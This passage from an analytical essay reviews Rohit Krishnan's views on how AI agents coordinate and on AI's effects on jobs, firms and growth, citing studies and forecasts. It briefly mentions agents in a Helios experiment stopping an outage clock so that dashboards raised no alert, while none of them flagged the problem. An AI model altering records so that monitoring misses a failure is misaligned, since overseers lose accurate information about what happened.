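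The single agent did best at coding, which Krishnan says required one model to keep track of the whole program and its unusual cases. It won two of the five tasks and tied a third. The hub won only one, a rewrite of existing code with naturally separate parts: checking the input, calculating discounts and assembling the result. The market was clearly better at reasoning, where it could recover from a bad first answer, and only its runs solved the hardest problem.

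A hub uses tokens to plan, review and combine work, which a single agent doesn't, so its results have to justify the extra cost. In this test it cost more than three times as much as the single agent and scored half a point lower. With only 15 tasks, the half-point gap could be luck, but the difference in cost is too large to dismiss.

The market's result is harder to interpret because, as readers of Strange Loop Canon noticed, the essay's diagram gave only the market a judge and a chance to retry, which any of the three arrangements could have used. In a reply that was evidently his, Krishnan said that the aim was to find an effective way to organize models, and that even a naive market did about as well as the usual hierarchy. His reply doesn't settle whether the bidding contributed anything. The objection doesn't affect the comparison between the hub and the single agent, since neither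 had the retry loop.

Another reader argued that hubs offer predictable costs on specialized, well-structured work. Krishnan agreed that hubs suit tasks people already know how to break down, but said much of the work agents do isn't like that yet.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Across 260 configurations, the researchers kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and varied only the coordination and the model's capability. The main conclusion, stated in the title, fits Krishnan's advice to start with one strong agent. It also suggests that teams could be worth using for fewer tasks as models improve. But agents that belong to different people would still have to deal with one another, however capable they were.

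### The agentic commons

A commons is a resource that many people share, such as a pasture. Each farmer gains by adding a cow, but all of them share the damage to the grass, so together they graze too many. The phrase "agentic commons" comes from the title of Krishnan's earlier essay with Imas, and in *Homo Agenticus* Krishnan applies it to attention. An agent uses almost no resources to ask for attention, but the recipient has to spend time or tokens on the request.

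If 50 agents each send a manager six questions a day, and each question takes two minutes to answer, the manager has ten hours of work. Every question may be worth asking from the sender's point of view, and an agent that asked nothing would save the manager only 12 minutes. Krishnan expects spam, duplicated work and "false motion", by which he means activity that achieves nothing. The same can happen when the recipient is another agent.

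This prediction doesn't fit easily with the agents he describes elsewhere. Agents that avoid asking for help are unlikely to flood anybody with questions on their own initiative, and the problem at Helios was that nobody raised the alarm. A flood seems more likely to come from owners who tell their agents to contact as many people as possible, since agents follow instructions.

Limiting requests could also make a failure like the one at Helios more likely. If interrupting the manager is difficult or expensive, agents will send fewer trivial questions, but they may also not mention a clock that should be running. Charging for attention would work well only if agents could tell which messages were worth the price, and in *MarketBench* most models were bad at judging even whether they could fix a bug.

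## Jobs, firms and growth: how much change and how fast, 2025 to December 2026

Krishnan expects agents to spread through companies quickly, even if the agents coordinate badly. That doesn't settle how much change he expects, because models can improve faster than firms adopt them, firms can adopt them without cutting jobs, and jobs can disappear without much extra growth. He has written about model progress, adoption, jobs and growth, sometimes with dates and percentages but often without them.

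### Work as a strategy game

In August 2025 Krishnan published the essay *The future of work is playing a videogame*. He has since compared future work to StarCraft, a strategy game in which the player watches a map, reacts to alerts and gives orders to dozens of units that then act on their own. In *The future of work is world models*, which was online by May 2026, he expects the average company to have far more agents than human employees "within a few years", but he gives no more precise date and no ratio.

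No executive could read everything that thousands of agents did overnight. Krishnan therefore proposes management by exception, in which the executive looks at what broke or improved and simulates a response before ordering it. This requires a "world model" of the business, software that tracks its current state and predicts what each action would do. Waymo and Tesla built world models to train self-driving cars. Krishnan gives the example of a property company whose district manager asks about a $60,000 roof repair. The software has data showing that a similar run of complaints came four to six months before a bill of over $500,000, so it can compare the cost of repairing now with the cost of waiting.

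A reader who had spent more than 25 years installing large business systems thought this went too far, because much of how a company works depends on trust, fear and who can block what, and people don't write that down. The reader also worried that executives who could see everything live would react to every fluctuation, like traders watching a market. Another commenter pointed out that you can check whether a roof leaks, but a board may wait years to learn whether its decision was right.

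Management by exception also requires that exceptions appear in the records. In Krishnan's own experiment at Helios, the agents stopped the outage clock, and after that a dashboard would have raised no alert. A simulation built on those records would have started with false information about the company.

Krishnan already works somewhat like the player in his comparison. In February 2026 he told Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter *Exponential View*, that he ran about 20 agents at once and had used 50 billion tokens in a month. One agent was building a small music program, another was comparing his forecasts with the day's news, and a third was managing his to-do list over Telegram. Most of the growth in his use came from questions he wouldn't previously have bothered to ask. He expected to have 200 agents within a couple of years, because he thought work that then cost $1,000 a day would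 cost $1 a day in 2028.

Krishnan's agents mostly do separate jobs, so they have little to coordinate. In the podcast *Rohit Krishnan*, he said he hadn't met many people who could successfully run ten agents on one codebase, because it is hard to know what you want from all of them. One exception is Peter Steinberger, who works on the agent software OpenClaw. He reported that about 100 agents had used 603 billion tokens, at a cost of $1.3 million, in the 30 days to May 16, 2026. They review proposed changes, look for security problems and find duplicate reports. These tasks are easy to divide, and Krishnan's tests also found a hub of agents most useful for tasks like that. The number of agents could therefore grow very quickly before anyone solves the coordination problems Krishnan describes.

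### How many agents the chips and power allow

In January 2025, Krishnan tried to put some limits on forecasts like the one that 60–80% of jobs could go within a decade. He imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the mental work people do, that ran on one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of the time. The chip would draw about 500 watts. He expected data centres worldwide to have 96 gigawatts for their critical equipment by 2026, of which AI might use 40%:

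96 GW × 40% ÷ 500 W ≈ 77 million chips

Krishnan roughly halved this to allow for overheating and other practical limits, which left 40 million agents. He counted each as three workers because it would work day and night, and compared the total to doubling the US workforce of 168 million. But the total is only 120 million, and it is a worldwide figure. The world has well over 3 billion workers, so the agents would add only 3 or 4% to their number, though he guessed that they would also be more productive.

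Chips looked scarcer than electricity. Krishnan estimated that the world would need about 33 million to start with and would have to replace them every one to three years. Nvidia was aiming at the time to make 1.5 to 2 million a year.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption of one chip per agent. A reader objected that the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year, so by 2030 the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 or more. Krishnan replied that exponential trends outweigh everything else in a calculation, so he had started from a fixed amount of power. That is a reasonable way to get a first number. But if chips became ten times as efficient, the same electricity would run 400 million agents, so the estimate is a much better upper limit on AI's power use than on the work AI can do.

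He also considered using the same resources for very hard problems. If each attempt took a thousand times the effort and 1% succeeded, 40 million agents' worth of computing would produce 400 breakthroughs. He doubted that many would be on the level of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but thought a few inevitably would be. He expected such discoveries to be the hardest to turn directly into money, which is one reason spectacular progress in models may add little to growth at first.

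Krishnan doesn't give a date for AGI in any of these texts. His figures on the pace of improvement are mostly about price, and even the essay's 2030 setting comes from the electricity forecasts he used.

### The 2030 scenario

Krishnan is more definite about deployment. In *The AGI economy is coming faster than you think*, an article published by early July 2025, he expects rapid adoption in "one to five years, not one to five decades". He points to heavy investment, employers testing AI as a replacement for workers, and governments that regulate AI without stopping it. He gives Nvidia's quarterly revenue as $148 billion, but that figure fits a full year.

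Krishnan offers a hypothetical scenario for jobs and growth but doesn't say how likely it is. In it, AI adds one percentage point a year to global productivity from 2027, a projection he takes from Goldman Sachs. Entry-level white-collar employment falls by perhaps 30% by 2030. Unemployment peaks in the high single digits in the United States and reaches the low teens in parts of continental Europe. This would be very bad for people starting out, but it is milder than what Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had warned of. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%.

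Krishnan says the extra productivity would make the world about 6% richer by 2030, or $6 trillion. One extra percentage point a year for four years would add only about 4%. Either gain would be large by ordinary standards but far below the double-digit annual growth that some people in AI predict. The article's title is therefore much more a claim about adoption and disruption than about growth.

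Krishnan also thinks the gains would go to a few people unless governments acted. In his scenario, incomes rise by 15% for high earners, stay flat at the median and fall for the bottom quarter. Much depends on who owns the computing power, how fast electricity grids expand, and whether people find enough "meta-work" (supplying, steering and judging the models). One remedy he suggests is a tax of 0.5% or more on AI companies' computing to pay for retraining, although he isn't sure it should happen. He also notes that real interest rates of 4% or more could cut off the investment that all this depends on.

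### Smaller units and more senior workers

In *Silicon Valley has entered its superstar engineer era*, published the same month, Krishnan describes an industry where the gains had already concentrated. By his count, about 200 people built GPT-4, and Meta was offering some researchers packages worth $300 million. He explains that when every lab sells similar products, model quality sets a company apart, and a handful of people can determine it. This is good evidence about AI labs but weak evidence about a dental chain or a shipping company, where no single employee could improve the product so much.

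In spring 2026 he applied a version of the idea to companies in general. He told a podcast interviewer he expected fewer layers of management and more small units with the freedom to act, because people at the bottom could now control things that once required a hierarchy. A company might become more like a city, where people have a place to build and decide for themselves what to build. Krishnan called this "a far-out prediction" and gave no date. The interviewer replied that better coordination tools could just as easily let large bureaucracies grow, and Krishnan agreed this was plausible.

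Coase's theory doesn't settle the matter either, because agents may lower the cost of managing people inside a firm as well as of dealing with people outside it. Each Helios agent looked after its own department and the customer's credit was left to nobody, which is a warning for the smaller units. Units with more freedom would still need shared records and clear owners, just as a city has land records and courts.

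Krishnan sounded more optimistic about professional jobs in *Rohit Krishnan* than in the 2030 scenario. He had recently used a lawyer for a property matter in Britain and found that GPT could list the options at least as well as the lawyer could. The lawyer was useful because he knew which option tended to work. "Every lawyer is now a senior lawyer," Krishnan concluded. He expected next year's first-year associates to need the skills of today's third-years, and thought the world would need more lawyers, bankers and consultants. He said that when he was at McKinsey, his team's first-day answer to a client matched an entire study from the 1990s, yet demand for consultants had grown.

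The two forecasts can both be right if firms hire fewer beginners and more experienced people. But Krishnan put no number on employment in 2026, so it isn't clear whether he had changed his mind about the 30%. When his interviewer asked how anyone would get a first job in such a profession, he answered that the first job would become more complex. His answer doesn't explain how a beginner would learn which option tends to work. Lawyers have usually learned this through years of doing the routine tasks that agents now do.

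Krishnan doubted that every occupation would survive by moving up to higher-level work. Call centres already manage people through dashboards, "like machines", so he thought AI could plausibly replace some of that work. In January 2025 he had also imagined jobs that would last only until AI learned to do them. If a few hundred thousand examples could take an AI from doing 60% of a task well to doing 90%, people might spend part of each job recording how they did it, then move on once the AI had learned. He thought many of these jobs would still be well paid, because employers have to compete for workers with industries where productivity is rising faster.

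Krishnan suspected in the podcast that productivity was already improving in the digital sector, and he expected slower gains in the physical world, where regulations, tariffs and logistics get in the way. He gave no figures. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has argued that AI caused a US productivity boom in 2025, citing a revision that removed about 403,000 jobs from the year's payroll growth. Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, but the revision doesn't show that AI was the cause, and the economics writer Noah Smith concluded that nobody knows whether it was.

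### The slowest step

In January 2025, Krishnan wrote that if AI still needs people to correct it, the bottleneck remains "the people and their decision making". In that case, he expected some unemployment and a lot more economic activity, as if everyone had extremely successful productivity tools.

A sum shows how strong the effect could be. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and agents make 80 of them instant, while the other 20 still need a person. Somebody who used to finish one job in 100 hours can now finish five, and better agents can't raise this any further unless they take over some of the remaining 20 hours. In general,

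maximum output = 1 / (1 − share of the job made instant)

times the old output. At 90% the limit is tenfold and at 95% it is twentyfold, so the last few steps matter far more than the first few. New work has the opposite effect. If checking the agents adds 10 hours, the fivefold gain falls to about 3.3.

Software is the best place to look for this, because agents have improved most there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation is rough, since more activity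 isn't the same as more speed and 180% is the top of the range, but it suggests that most of the work of releasing software isn't writing code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against the fear that the extra code was junk. But the same share of twice as many changes still means twice as many reversals to deal with, and developers told to double a number may also split their work into smaller pieces.

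The findings are compatible, because a good change can still wait for someone to review it, combine it with others and decide that customers want it. An April commentary in Fortune (2026) named checking code as the next bottleneck and described executives and engineers who doubted that their teams were more productive. It predicted that companies would respond with agents that test changes after release and repair them. If those agents worked, they would also take over some of the work that people still do.

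Spending is an even poorer measure of output than code. An August article in Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. It also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that an agent may use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. These figures support Krishnan's claim that firms are adopting agents quickly, but they also make his 50 billion tokens hard to interpret, since a user can spend a lot on an agent that is working on the wrong thing.

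The strongest evidence that the human share can shrink comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. Agents attempt real freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and the index measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

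A client still has to find out which two. The models in *MarketBench* mostly couldn't predict their own failures, and if newer models can't either, somebody has to check all five. Freelance projects also have a written brief and a finished product to hand over, unlike much of the work inside a company. Even so, anyone who assumed in 2025 that people would always have to do most of such a project was badly wrong within a year.

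### Faster and slower forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster change than Krishnan does in any of his dated forecasts. According to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

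The AI Futures Project's best answer to the bottleneck argument is that the human 20% isn't fixed. AI that can do research can also work on the steps that still need people, and at 99% automation the maximum speedup is a hundredfold. Krishnan's best reply is that somebody still needs local knowledge, such as what the customer wants, when the chips will arrive and which records are wrong. This reply is weaker for an AI lab, which can run an experiment and measure the result, than for a property company whose software systems can't exchange data. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about research in 2027 while Krishnan's modest growth figures remain accurate for several more years.

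Financial markets offer some support for modest growth figures. If growth of 20% a year were close, people would want to borrow against their much richer future, and real interest rates should rise sharply. They haven't, which Noah Smith has discussed as a puzzle. But markets can be wrong, and most forecasters have been wrong recently. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had reached 94% by September.

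Todd's results are a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes models will improve slowly. They also fit Krishnan's prediction of rapid adoption, since the revenue came from paying customers. They don't show that jobs or growth will change as quickly, because test scores and revenue measure only how models perform and what users spend on them. Todd also found that AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, which is a reason to treat Amodei's warning about jobs with some caution.

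In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will determine how quickly the effects follow. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Krishnan agrees with much of this. He also attributes AI's lead in coding to checkable answers, and almost everything he lists as necessary for a company of agents is an institution. He is more impatient about deployment, and he treats the missing institutions as things that engineers can build and test in a simulator.

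Someone who expects faster change could reply that old organizations don't have to adapt if new ones replace them. A start-up designed around agents has no middle managers to retrain and no incompatible systems to connect. Start-ups may well replace older firms in software, where a new firm can reach customers quickly. Replacement would take longer in medicine, construction or law, because start-ups would need the same licences, inspections and court dates as existing firms.
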